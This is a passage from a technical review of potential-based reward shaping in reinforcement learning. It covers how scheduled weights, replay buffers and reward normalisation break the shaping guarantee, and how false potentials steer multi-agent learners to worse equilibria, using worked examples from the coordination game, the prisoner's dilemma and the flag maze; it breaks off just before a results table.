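Designers often want strong guidance early in training and less later, so they compute the shaping reward F as usual and multiply it by a weight w that falls over time. An agent that arrives in s' then receives wγΦ(s'), but the weight has fallen to w' by the time it leaves, so it loses only w'Φ(s'). After discounting, it keeps γ(w − w')Φ(s').

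Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, which treats the product wΦ as a potential that changes over time:

F = γw'Φ(s') − wΦ(s)

Here w and w' are the weights at the times the agent arrived in s and s'. None of the methods with scheduled weights in Bahrpeyma's survey uses this form.

Multiplying the shaping reward F by a changing weight w can make the worse action look better, even with a perfect potential. Suppose an agent can move to X, which gives a reward of 0 immediately and 10 on the next step, or to Y, which gives 3 immediately and 8 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, moving to X is worth 9 and moving to Y is worth 10.2. The designer sets each state's potential to its true value, which is 10.2 for the starting state, 10 for X and 8 for Y. If w falls from 1 to 0 after the first move, w times F is 0.9 × 10 − 10.2 = −1.2 for X and 0.9 × 8 − 10.2 = −3 for Y. The totals are then 7.8 for X and 7.2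 for Y, so X looks better. With the correct form, both moves get a shaping reward of −10.2, and Y's total remains 1.2 higher.

A weight rarely falls this fast. If it falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, only about a hundred-thousandth of each potential fails to cancel. Once the weight reaches zero, a single learner that continues to explore can unlearn any remaining error. Independent learners may have settled on a different equilibrium by then, though the error is probably too small to matter on such a slow schedule. Designers can also avoid the problem by keeping the weight constant within each episode and changing it only between episodes. If terminal states have a potential of zero, the shaping terms then cancel as before.

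A wrong discount factor causes a related failure. Devlin and Kudenko state that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one in the agent's own update rule. Suppose a designer omits it and uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) for an agent that discounts by 0.9. Arriving in s' then adds Φ(s') to the agent's return, but leaving it subtracts only 0.9Φ(s') after discounting, so the agent gains a tenth of the state's potential on every visit.

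The three-state path from the previous section shows the effect of leaving γ out of the shaping formula. The designer had the map backwards and assigned potentials of 20, 10 and 0 to A, B and C. With the correct formula, the direct route to C still beat staying in A by 9. Without γ, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0 for staying in A and a discounted total of −10 − 9 = −19 for taking the direct route. The task's own reward raises the direct route's total to −10, which is still worse than staying in A forever.

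### Potentials learned from advice

A potential scores states, but people often have advice about actions, such as pushing a cart in the direction its pole is leaning. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003, with F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a). Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues pointed out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) that these potentials are awkward to write by hand. For example, if an expert gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, an agent without discounting receives 0 − 1 = −1 for following the recommendation.

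Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to state the extra reward directly. In their method, the expert supplies any reward function R†, and the program learns a second table of action values, Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once this table has settled, its entries satisfy, on average,

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a')

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a). The shaping reward therefore has the potential-based form and also equals the expert's reward on average.

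In a 2015 test of the method, an agent had to reach the bottom right corner of a 20 by 20 grid and received an extra reward for every step right or down. An agent given this reward directly learned to collect it by moving in a loop, and got worse at reaching the goal as it trained. An agent that used the method to learn a potential from the reward avoided the loop and learned faster than one without advice. The method also did better than the alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart. Both tests used helpful advice, so they don't show how the method handles wrong advice.

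But there is reason to doubt this result. An arbitrary extra reward can change the best policy, so a shaping reward that equals it on average should be able to do so too. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

A potential over actions lowers the value of each action by a different amount, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues had calculated the correction by adding up the shaping rewards from the very first step of training. This gave Φ0(s,a), the initial potential, and since the table started at zero they concluded that no correction was necessary. Their calculation holds only for the first state and action that the agent visits. At a later time t the shaped value is

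Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φt(s,a)

where Φt is the potential that the program has learned so far. For a fixed policy, −Φt settles at the discounted total of advice that the agent can expect. An agent that leaves out the correction then ranks actions by task reward plus advice, which is what it would do if the designer had simply added the advice to the reward.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Across 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the best policy, even when the researchers raised the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50%. Agents that added Φt back found the best policy.

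When the advice pointed towards the goal, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without any advice. Behboudian and colleagues explained that positive advice drives the potentials further and further below zero. The value that the agent adds back is therefore more negative than the value used in its earlier shaping rewards, which makes the recommended actions look worse. Neither version could accept arbitrary advice, preserve the best policy and speed up learning from good advice at the same time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) repeats the finding that the original conversion can alter the best policy, and Bahrpeyma classes the method among those without a guarantee.

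Helpful advice did not visibly harm the original method in either set of experiments, but misleading advice can change both single-agent tasks and games. In the coordination game from the introduction, with payoffs of 10 at (a0, b0) and 5 at (a1, b1), suppose the first agent gets advice worth 11 for playing a1. If the second agent plays b0, the first now gets 0 + 11 = 11 from a1 and only 10 from a0, so (a0, b0), the better equilibrium, disappears.

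### Stored and rescaled rewards in deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. Many programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and train the network on random samples from it. Replay does not break the cancellation when the potential is fixed, however wrong the potential is, because a stored shaping reward would be the same if it were recomputed later.

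The guarantee can fail to apply when the potential changes during training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so it changed throughout training. They proved convergence for learners that store values in a table and reported faster training on Atari games with neural networks, but their proof does not cover networks that learn from stored rewards.

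Suppose a designer corrects the potential of a state s1 from 10 to 0. The buffer still contains old moves into s1, each with a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but new moves out of s1 carry no penalty to offset that bonus. A network that trains on a mixture of the two will overestimate the value of going to s1, even though the current potential is right. The error should fade as new transitions replace the old ones, unless the potential changes again. Any change in the potential can cause this error, including an improvement to a good potential.

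Bahrpeyma compares ways of handling stored rewards. The program can keep the potentials that applied when the agent made each move. This preserves the cancellation along the original sequence of moves, but a random sample mixes moves from different periods, so the network's target keeps shifting. Alternatively, the program can recompute both potentials in every stored transition from the latest version of the potential function, as Müller and Kudenko did after each update of their network. The learner then faces an ordinary task with a fixed potential until the next update changes the task. Updating only the arrival state's potential is an error because it breaks the cancellation. Learners that add up rewards over several steps before each update need the same care. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

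Programs also often divide rewards by a running estimate of their typical size. Dividing every reward by the same positive number would be harmless. But if the estimate changes between two steps, the γΦ(s') added at the first step and the Φ(s') subtracted at the next are divided by different numbers, so they don't cancel. This is the same failure as with a changing weight, and it can happen even with a good potential.

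The agent's behaviour can change the estimate of its reward scale. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, the potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stayed at its starting distance earned a bonus of 0.01 per step, for an undiscounted total of 3.24 over a full episode. In a successful episode of 20 steps, the same part of the shaping reward came to only about 0.1. As the agent improved, the scale of its rewards changed, and so did the number the program divided them by. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore describe the equivalence between shaped and unshaped learning as only approximate in their experiments. A designer who wants it to be exact can measure the scale in a trial run and divide by that number throughout training.

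## How can unchanged equilibria still leave the agents worse off?

Even when the guarantee fully applies, a false potential can lead several learners to settle on a poor equilibrium although a better one is available. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2011 with a false potential that cut two agents' chance of reaching the best equilibrium from 72% to zero.

### Why a lone learner recovers and a group may not

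The six-state coordination game from the previous section shows where the difference comes from. The first agent chooses between the safe route through x3, which is worth 9 to each agent, and x2, where the reward is 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they differ.

A single learner that chose for both agents would keep a separate estimate for each pair of actions in x2. The pair (a, a) would give 10 on every trial, so enough trials would correct the effect of a false potential.

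Two independent learners have no such fixed target, because each keeps only two estimates in x2, one for a and one for b, and the value of a depends on the other agent's current behavior. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability p, a visit to x2 is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 9 only if p is above 0.95. Early in training p is about one half, so x2 is worth about 0 and the first agent is right to prefer the safe route. But once it takes that route, the agents rarely visit x2, so they have little chance to learn to match each other or to correct their low estimates.

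Random exploration occasionally takes the agents back to x2, but it also makes it harder for them to coordinate there. If the second agent picks an action at random 10% of the time, half of those picks will be wrong, so it matches the first agent at most 95% of the time. At that rate, x2 is worth no more than x3. The agents therefore have to explore enough to discover that x2 can be worth more than x3, and then explore less to get that higher value.

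Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping even one agent changes which states all the agents visit and therefore what they learn. The group may then rarely or never experience the equilibrium it would have found without shaping.

### The six-state experiment

To test this, Devlin and Kudenko ran the game in 2011 with three pairs of Q-learners, all with a discount factor of 1. The first pair received no shaping. The second had a good potential of 5 for x1, 10 for x2 and 15 for x4, which rises along the route to the best outcome. The third had a bad potential, which gave the 15 to x5, the state that agents reach by choosing different actions. All other states had a potential of 0. Each pair trained for 100,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times.

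Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. With the good potential, they reached it 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were more likely to reach it than the unshaped agents ever became. With the bad potential, the rate quickly fell to 0%. These agents settled on the safe route rather than x5, which the potential encouraged, because choosing different actions is not an equilibrium.

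The agents with the bad potential also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the agents without shaping. A designer who looked only at convergence speed would have concluded that the bad potential helped.

The loss was small in this game because the safe route gives almost as much reward as the best one. If every unshaped agent that missed the best outcome took the safe route, the average reward across all unshaped agents was about 9.7, compared with 9 with the bad potential. The loss would be much larger in a game where the safe route gave less reward, but that route would also be less attractive to the agents.

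Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria, but it can still stabilise an undesirable convention if that convention was already an equilibrium. Bahrpeyma warns that arbitrary shaping of individual agents may "stabilise undesirable conventions", but contrasts it too sharply with potential-based shaping.

### The shaped payoffs, worked by hand

Each episode in the experiment had three steps, so the agents left the final state as well and had to repay its potential. Suppose the task's reward arrives on entering the final state, and the potential is 0 once the episode is over. The bad potential then gives each agent the following rewards:

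| Route | First step | Second step | Third step | Shaped total | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x4 (same action) | 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| x2, x5 (different actions) | 5 | −10 + 5 = −5 | −15 | −15 | −10 |
| x3, x6 (safe route) | −5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Shaping lowers all three totals by 5, so choosing the same action in x2 is still better than the safe route by 1 and better than choosing different actions by 20. The first agent still needs its partner to match it more than 95% of the time before x2 is worth the risk.

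However, shaping changes the rewards for the second step, which the agents learn from first. Without shaping, matching gives 10 and failing to match gives −10, a difference of 20. The good potential widens the difference to 35, with rewards of 15 and −20. The bad potential narrows it to 5, with rewards of 0 and −5. The remaining 15 arrives only when the agents leave x5, and they need further visits to connect it with their choice in x2.

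For example, this can prevent coordination when the learning rate is 0.1 and all estimates start at 0. Without shaping, the first time both agents choose a, each raises its estimate for a to 1. Its estimate for b is still 0, so it chooses a again on the next visit. After ten successes, the estimate for a is about 6.5. If one agent then picks b at random, the other's estimate for a falls only to about 4.9, so that agent continues to choose a.

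With the bad potential, a success brings a reward of 0. The estimate for *a* therefore stays at 0, equal to the estimate for *b*, however often the agents succeed. If the first agent then chooses *a* and the second chooses *b* on one visit, both receive −5, and each agent's estimate for the action it chose drops to −0.5. On the next visit, the first agent prefers *b* and the second prefers *a*, so they fail again.

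The first agent gives up on x2 after only a few failures. Once it has learned what the safe route is worth, it compares that route's total of 4 with 5 plus its estimate of x2, so it switches as soon as the estimate falls below −1. The agents are right that they would do badly in x2 at that point, but they stop practising before they have learned to coordinate.

This is only one way the result can arise. Devlin and Kudenko do not trace individual runs or report the learning rate or the amount of exploration.

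### A bonus without repayment

For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko trained another pair of agents with a bonus that was not potential-based. These agents received 5, 10 and 30 for entering x1, x2 and x5, and none of this was later deducted. They learned to choose different actions, which none of the other agents did.

If we leave out the bonus for x1, which is the same on every route, choosing different actions now gives 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, choosing the same action gives 20, and the safe route gives 9. Failing to coordinate has become an equilibrium, and the old equilibria have disappeared.

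The bonus for x5 was twice as large as the potential of x5 in the other experiment, so the two results are not exactly comparable. With a bonus of 15, choosing different actions would give 15 and choosing the same action would still give 20. The safe route would give only 9, so the first agent would always do better to go to x2, and the bonus might even have helped. The control shows that a bonus that is never subtracted can create a bad equilibrium, depending on its size, whereas a potential that is later subtracted cannot do so at any size.

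### The same false potential can also help

Two years later, the same kind of false potential had the opposite effect. In the doctoral thesis *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) repeated the experiment with a safe reward of 5 instead of 9, a discount factor of 0.99 and only 500 episodes per run. Without shaping, the agents found the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Agents with the good potential did considerably better, and agents with the false potential, which favoured x5, did better still.

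Devlin attributes this surprising result to the potential of x2. Both potentials reward the move from x1 to x2, which encourages the agents to visit x2 and gives them more chances to coordinate there. Devlin adds that a success in x2 still brings a positive reward and a failure brings a negative one. With the potentials as listed, however, a success brings 0 and a failure about −5, though success is still better.

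The false potential therefore attracts the agents to x2, where they need to be, but also makes success there harder to distinguish from failure. The lower safe reward favours the attraction. With a safe reward of 5, the first agent gives up on x2 only when its estimate falls below about −5, instead of −1, so the agents can fail many more times before abandoning it. They also need to match only 75% of the time, rather than 95%, for x2 to be worth the risk.

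The exploration schedule probably mattered too. In 2013 the agents began by acting at random 30% of the time, and this rate fell by 1% after every episode. The first agent therefore made only about 30 random opening moves in a run, and about half of these would have taken the safe route. Agents without shaping had little chance to return to x2 after a bad start, so anything that sent them there helped. Even when Devlin drew the potentials at random and kept changing them throughout training, the agents reached the best outcome more often than they did without shaping, including when the random potentials favoured x5.

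One potential in the thesis gave 5, 10 and 15 to x1, x3 and x6, and it harmed the agents every time by leading them to learn the safe route. In a sense it was less wrong than the potential that favoured x5, since x6 does give a reward. But the outcome it favoured was an equilibrium, so the agents could settle there, whereas they could only pass through x5. A potential that favours a mediocre equilibrium can therefore do more harm than one that favours a terrible outcome where the agents cannot stay.

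A game this small can show that a false potential can change which equilibrium the agents reach, and its payoffs are simple enough to check by hand. It cannot show how often this happens in larger tasks, or that a given false potential will do harm. The designers chose the potentials to illustrate the theory, and Devlin selected the 2013 learning settings from a large set because they gave clear results. Changing one payoff and the training schedule reversed the effect.

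### Leading another learner to cooperate

Designers can also use shaping to steer a group towards a better equilibrium. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shaped the rewards of one of two agents that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives 0.

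In a single round, each agent always does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium and a potential cannot change it. A designer who wants cooperation in a single round has to change the game. For example, Garrido-Merchán shows that mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium if each agent receives the sum of both rewards. But in the repeated game, agents can react to the previous round, which creates more equilibria that a potential can favour.

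Babes and colleagues let their agents remember one round, so the state was the pair of actions just played. They found that three of the 16 deterministic strategies are the best reply to themselves from every state. One always defects. Another, called grim, cooperates until the other agent defects. The third, called Pavlov, cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and otherwise defects. Pavlov had by far the highest average reward, so they used its state values as the potential.

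These values assume no exploration and the experiment's discount factor of 0.9. Two Pavlov players who did the same thing in the last round cooperate forever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If they did different things, they defect once and then cooperate forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 10.

The potential adds the same amount to the initial estimates for both actions, so it doesn't directly favour cooperation. But an agent that keeps defecting against a defector lowers its estimate for defecting while its estimate for cooperating remains high, so after a while it tries cooperating. If the other agent is also learning, it may cooperate in response.

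Babes and colleagues ran 1,000 games of 40,000 rounds against an ordinary Q-learner and averaged the rewards over the last 5,000 rounds:

| Agent playing the ordinary Q-learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 |
| With shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 |

The researchers conclude that the shaped agent consistently leads the other to cooperate, but almost all of the benefit came in the worse runs. The typical run was about as good without shaping, and the better runs were slightly worse with it. The shaping protected against a bad equilibrium in a game where ordinary learners often found the good one anyway.

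The same potential had a lasting effect only when the other agent was also learning. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the best strategy is to defect every time, which is worth 40, so the Pavlov values of 28 and 30 are wrong. Yet the shaped agent learned to exploit this opponent as well as the unshaped one did, and both had a median reward of 3.965. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, and the agent had enough time to correct its estimates.

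How fast the other agent adapts also matters. In the experiment, the ordinary Q-learner had a learning rate of 0.02, twice the shaped agent's. Babes and colleagues report that if the opponent's learning rate is too low, the shaped agent adapts to the opponent instead of leading it, and loses its advantage. An accurate potential therefore depends on an assumption about how the other agent learns, as well as on the rules of the game.

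### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Shaping a tabular Q-learner is equivalent to changing its initial estimates, so research on initial beliefs is relevant here. Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, simulated a market in which one agent learned a model of how the others would respond to it. The market reliably settled, but the outcome was highly sensitive to the agent's initial belief, and the agent's actions tended to bring about what it expected. Depending on that belief, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it had not modeled the others.

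The market reached what Wellman and Hu call a conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because the beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise.

The distinction applies to the safe route in the six-state game. Strictly, the safe route is a Nash equilibrium only if the second agent's choice in x2 is unpredictable. If the second agent would always choose b there, the first could go to x2, also choose b and receive 10. The choice is unpredictable when there is enough exploration. As exploration fades, it becomes predictable, but the first agent no longer visits x2 to find out. Some of the agents that Devlin and Kudenko counted as having reached the safe equilibrium may have stayed on the safe route because of an outdated belief about the other agent's choice.

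More recent theory gives exact conditions under which initial estimates decide the outcome. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself. Both players share one table of estimates, remember only the previous round, and begin by always defecting. The paper proves that, without exploration, they move to the Pavlov strategy if their initial estimates are optimistic enough, but not too optimistic.

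With the payoffs and discount factor from the 2008 experiment, these conditions require the initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to be above 10 and below about 19.5. Defecting forever is worth 10, so the players never have a reason to try cooperating unless the estimate is higher than that. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between about 19.5 and 30. Bertrand and colleagues ran experiments with their own payoffs, and the players did not reach Pavlov when any one of the conditions failed.

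The parallel with shaping is only partial. A player that begins by defecting must have a higher estimate for defecting than for cooperating, whereas a potential raises both equally. Babes and colleagues' potential also falls outside the range, because it assigns 30 to the state after mutual defection. However, the proof does not cover their two agents, which learned separately, because it requires both players to share one table.

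The study also shows that the equilibrium that is better for the agents may not be better for everyone. Bertrand and colleagues were interested in pricing programs, where mutual cooperation means competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Changing the starting point or the way agents learn

Researchers often describe equilibrium selection using basins of attraction. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. For tabular Q-learners, a fixed potential moves the starting point but doesn't change the basins of the original learning process. A false potential does lasting harm if it moves the starting point into the basin of a worse equilibrium.

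A newer approach moves the borders instead. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) studied agents that adjust their policies directly, without a table of action values. The researchers added a correction to each agent's updates to account for how its behaviour will influence what the other agents learn. They tested it on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone without risk. Ordinary learning led to cooperation from 27.0% of the 441 starting points on a grid, and the correction raised this to 42.6%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that accounted for each other's learning cooperated in 32 to 37% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary learners.

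Unlike potential-based shaping, the correction shifts the point where the agents settle, because it does not vanish at an equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore reduce it once the agents are in the right basin. In the stag hunt this made little difference, with 42.5% of runs ending in cooperation compared with 41.25% when they left the correction on. More than half of the starting points still led away from cooperation, which the method was designed to prevent.

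More exploration, a seemingly simpler way out of a bad basin, helped in one recent experiment. Abboud and Gal trained groups of agents to navigate a crowded grid with a shaping reward that a neural network learned during training. With too little exploration, the agents blocked one another or moved back and forth to collect small rewards. The network then learned from this narrow experience and reinforced the same behaviour. More exploration gave it a wider range of behaviour to learn from and helped break the cycle. Their shaping was not potential-based, so it may have changed the equilibria as well as which one the agents reached.

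In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, exploration can destroy the better equilibrium. In Bertrand and colleagues' study, when players chose the action they thought was worse in 20% of rounds, Pavlov was no longer stable and no run ended in cooperation. Among players whose initial estimates were optimistic, cooperation was most likely with little exploration and a low learning rate. Exploration can correct an agent's false belief about the environment, but it also makes the agent a less reliable partner.

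## What happens when each agent's shaping ignores the other agents?

Agents whose shaping ignores the other agents often head for the same subgoals, and an agent that arrives too late can lose its guidance for the rest of the task. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) describes this problem in a maze where two agents had to collect six flags. Typically one agent learned to collect all six while the other went straight to the exit. The pair did better than agents without shaping, but worse than agents whose plans divided the flags between them.

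The only false assumption in each agent's plan was that every flag would still be there when the agent arrived.

### Turning a plan into a potential

*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) developed the method for building these potentials for a single agent. The designer describes the task in STRIPS, a planning language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects. The flag maze needs only two kinds of action. MOVE takes the agent into a neighbouring room, and TAKE picks up a flag in the current room. A planning program then finds a sequence of these actions that collects every flag. The agent still has to learn how to cross each room.

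Every action in the plan leads to a new coarse state, which consists of the agent's room and the flags it holds. The potential depends on how far along the plan that state comes:

Φ(s) = ω × (number of the current plan step)

Devlin and Kudenko set the scale factor ω to the highest possible task reward divided by the number of steps in the plan. With a reward of 600 and a nine-step plan, each completed step adds about 67 to the potential.

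An agent that explores will often leave the plan. If states outside the plan had a potential of zero, leaving would bring a large penalty, so the agent keeps the potential of the last plan state it visited. The potential then depends on the agent's history, so Devlin and Kudenko treat it as dynamic. They set it to zero in the final state.

A plan gives only one sequence of steps, so it fails if any step is impossible. Grześ and Kudenko tested a plan that relied on a nonexistent door. They called the effect "destructive" for an agent that learned with SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates with the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. In a group, a step can become impossible even if the map is right, because another agent may already have taken the flag.

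### Two plans for the same flags

Devlin and Kudenko's maze had seven rooms, including two halls, and flags labelled A to F. Agent 1 started in hall A and agent 2 in room E, which contained flags E and F. Once both agents had reached the goal, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected. They received no other task reward, and the discount factor of 0.99 made this reward worth less the longer they took. Each agent perceived only its own position and the flags it held, so it couldn't see which flags the other had taken.

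Each agent's individual plan was to collect all six flags. Agent 1's plan had 17 steps and collected the flags in the order C, E, F, B, A, D. Agent 2's plan had 14 steps and collected them in the order F, E, C, B, A, D.

Suppose both agents follow their plans, and agent 1 takes flag C while agent 2 takes F and E. Agent 1 enters room E, which is step 4 of its plan, but step 5 requires it to hold flag E. Agent 2 enters room C, which is step 3 of its plan, but step 4 requires it to hold flag C. Neither agent can complete another step of its plan in that episode. Flags A, B and D are still in the maze, but neither agent gets a shaping reward for collecting them.

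Agent 1's potential at this point is 4 × 600/17, or about 141. While the potential stays at that value, every move brings a shaping reward of 0.99 × 141 − 141, or about −1.4, so the shaping no longer helps the agent tell whether it is walking towards flag B or just wandering.

The agents can avoid the conflict if agent 1 goes to the goal without taking any flags, because agent 2 can then complete its whole plan. Agent 1 loses no shaping reward by doing this, since its discounted total is the same on every route. It also receives the same team reward as agent 2.

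### Joint plans, individual plans and no shaping

For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko gave other agents joint plans that assigned flags A and B to agent 1 and flags F, E, C and D to agent 2. They ran each condition 30 times. All the agents learned quickly during the first 300 episodes, and the shaped agents ended with significantly higher rewards than the unshaped agents.

The agents with joint plans did best and consistently collected all six flags. Those with individual plans typically collected all six too, but agent 2 collected them all while agent 1 went directly to the goal. This took longer, so they earned less. For example, a reward of 600 is worth about 328 at the start if it arrives after 60 moves, but only about 180 after 120.

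Occasionally agent 1 collected flag D on its way, or more rarely D and A. These flags came last in agent 2's plan, and Devlin and Kudenko note that the agent that gave up its own plan always took flags from the end of the other's. This is probably because taking an early flag would have blocked the rest of agent 2's plan, while taking the last one removed only the final step.

Bahrpeyma also lists free-riding, where one agent benefits from others' work, as a risk of arbitrary shaping. In the flag maze, agent 1 learned to leave the work to agent 2 even with potential-based shaping. It could do this because the agents shared a reward, and it was a convenient way to coordinate because their plans conflicted.

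The result depends on one agent being able to complete the task alone. If two agents had to lift each flag together, one agent's departure would leave the team with no flags.

### Attempts to reduce the conflict

Devlin and Kudenko first tried to keep agent 1 involved by replacing the shared reward with a competitive one. Agent 1 began collecting flags, but the team no longer collected all six. Both agents followed their plans for the first two or three flags and then went to the goal, because they could not rely on the next flag being there. Agents with joint plans also stopped collecting all the flags. The difference between joint and individual plans shrank mainly because both groups did worse.

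Setting all initial estimates to 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more. Those with individual plans then sometimes learned to divide the flags as the joint plan did. Their average reward also rose, although the evidence for this improvement was weak (p = 0.064, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They took longer to learn and still did significantly worse than the agents with joint plans. With 12 flags, learning from optimistic initial estimates took so long that the researchers completed only one run.

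Other experiments used plans with less overlap. In one version, both agents still planned to collect all six flags, but in an order that delayed the first conflict until the second or third flag. In another, each agent planned to collect five flags, four of them in both plans. In the last, each planned to collect four flags, two of them in both plans, with no conflict before the third. When the initial estimates were zero, reducing the overlap improved the final reward. When they were optimistic, it mainly made learning faster. But writing such plans requires comparing the agents' intentions, which removes part of the advantage of planning separately.

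Adding a third agent did not make the conflict worse in a maze with 12 flags. Three agents with individual plans did about as well on average as two, while three agents without shaping did significantly worse than two. The third agent started in the middle, close to flags that had been about equally far from the other two. Most flags were now clearly closest to one agent, and the agents learned to divide them suitably. The amount of conflict therefore depends on where the agents start and how much their routes overlap, as well as on how many agents there are.

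### Potentials with more than one route

A potential built from an abstract MDP can also guide an agent towards an alternative when another agent takes a flag. An abstract MDP is a small, simplified model of the task, here with one state for every combination of room and collected flags. Solving it before training gives each abstract state a value, which becomes the potential of the detailed states that belong to it. The model uses the same knowledge as a plan but scores every combination instead of a single sequence.

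*Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2014) compared potentials based on individual plans with potentials based on individual abstract MDPs in the flag maze. With individual plans, one agent again collected all the flags while the other headed for the goal. With individual abstract MDPs, the agents shared the work and performed nearly as well as agents with a joint plan, although neither agent's model included the other. *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning* (Efthymiadis, 2014) reported the same pattern in larger mazes with 12 flags and either 7 or 12 rooms.

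The conflict over flag E is an example. Agent 1 is in room E with flag C, and agent 2 has already taken E and F. Suppose agent 1 turns back and collects B and A instead. The table gives agent 1's plan step number along this route and the number of abstract actions a lone agent would still need to collect all six flags. If the abstract MDP rewards only completion of the whole task, its potential rises whenever the number of remaining actions falls.

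| Agent 1's position | Flags held | Plan step | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room E | C | 4 | 13 |
| Room C | C | 3 | 14 |
| Hall B | C | 3 | 15 |
| Room B | C | 3 | 14 |
| Room B | B, C | 3 | 13 |
| Hall B | B, C | 3 | 12 |
| Hall A | B, C | 3 | 13 |
| Room A | B, C | 3 | 12 |
| Room A | A, B, C | 3 | 11 |

The plan-based potential falls once and then stays the same, so it doesn't encourage agent 1 to collect B or A. The abstract MDP's potential rises as the agent approaches each of these flags and again when it takes them. It still wrongly treats E and F as available, so it penalises agent 1 for leaving room E, but the agent can recover that loss by collecting other flags.

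Efthymiadis and colleagues interpret the conflict as incorrect knowledge. For agent 1, a flag that agent 2 has taken is much like a flag the designer put on the map by mistake. In their single-agent tests, such extra flags did not harm an agent with an abstract MDP, because other routes in the model still led to the goal. The flags did harm an agent with a plan, which received no guidance after the first impossible step.

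Comparing a flag that another agent takes to a flag that never existed is useful but incomplete. A lone agent can learn to ignore a flag that never existed because it is missing in every episode. But if agent 1 learns to leave flag E alone because agent 2 usually takes it, what agent 1 has learned becomes wrong as soon as agent 2 changes its route.

An earlier experiment also suggests that offering many routes can hurt learning. In 2008, Grześ and Kudenko found that a single SARSA agent did much worse with an abstract MDP than with a plan, even though both were accurate. In one run they examined, the agent with the abstract MDP visited 202 abstract states, while the agent with the plan visited 106. The agent with the abstract MDP tried so many promising routes that it did not learn any of the long ones well, and short routes that collected few flags soon looked better.

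The experiments differed in ways that could explain the opposite results. The 2008 agents used basic SARSA and explored less over time. The 2014 agents always chose 30% of their actions at random, and their version of SARSA passed each reward back over several recent steps at once. The 2014 method could also revise the abstract MDP from experience, which may have contributed to its success, though Efthymiadis and colleagues attribute the result to the many routes.

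Abstract MDPs also grow quickly. Seven rooms and six flags give 7 × 2⁶ = 448 abstract states, but 12 rooms and 12 flags give 49,152. Efthymiadis calls this a major drawback because solving the model can take a long time. STRIPS planners can handle larger tasks without having to list every state.

### Different shaping when agents meet

In many tasks, agents affect one another in only a few places. Warehouse vehicles, for example, mostly get in each other's way at the entrances to corridors. A potential that ignores the other vehicles is adequate elsewhere, so the designer could replace it only where they meet.

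De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues tested this idea in their 2016 paper *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*. They used Future Coordinating Q-learning, in which each agent at first considers only its own state. For each state it visits, the agent records the total reward it receives from then until the end of the episode, and groups these totals by the other agent's position. If a statistical test shows that the totals differ between positions, the agent starts considering the other agent's position in that state. Because the totals include later rewards, the agent can detect a conflict several steps before it happens.

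In one study's grid tasks, two agents had to reach the same goal, and they earned the full reward only if agent 1 arrived first. Each agent had a plan-based potential that led it to the goal, for use wherever it could ignore the other agent. When the algorithm detected an interaction, agent 1 kept this potential, but agent 2 switched to one that discouraged it from moving closer to agent 1.

In the larger grid, the full reward was 600, the highest reward for arriving in the wrong order was 300, and each collision cost 10. The averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes were:

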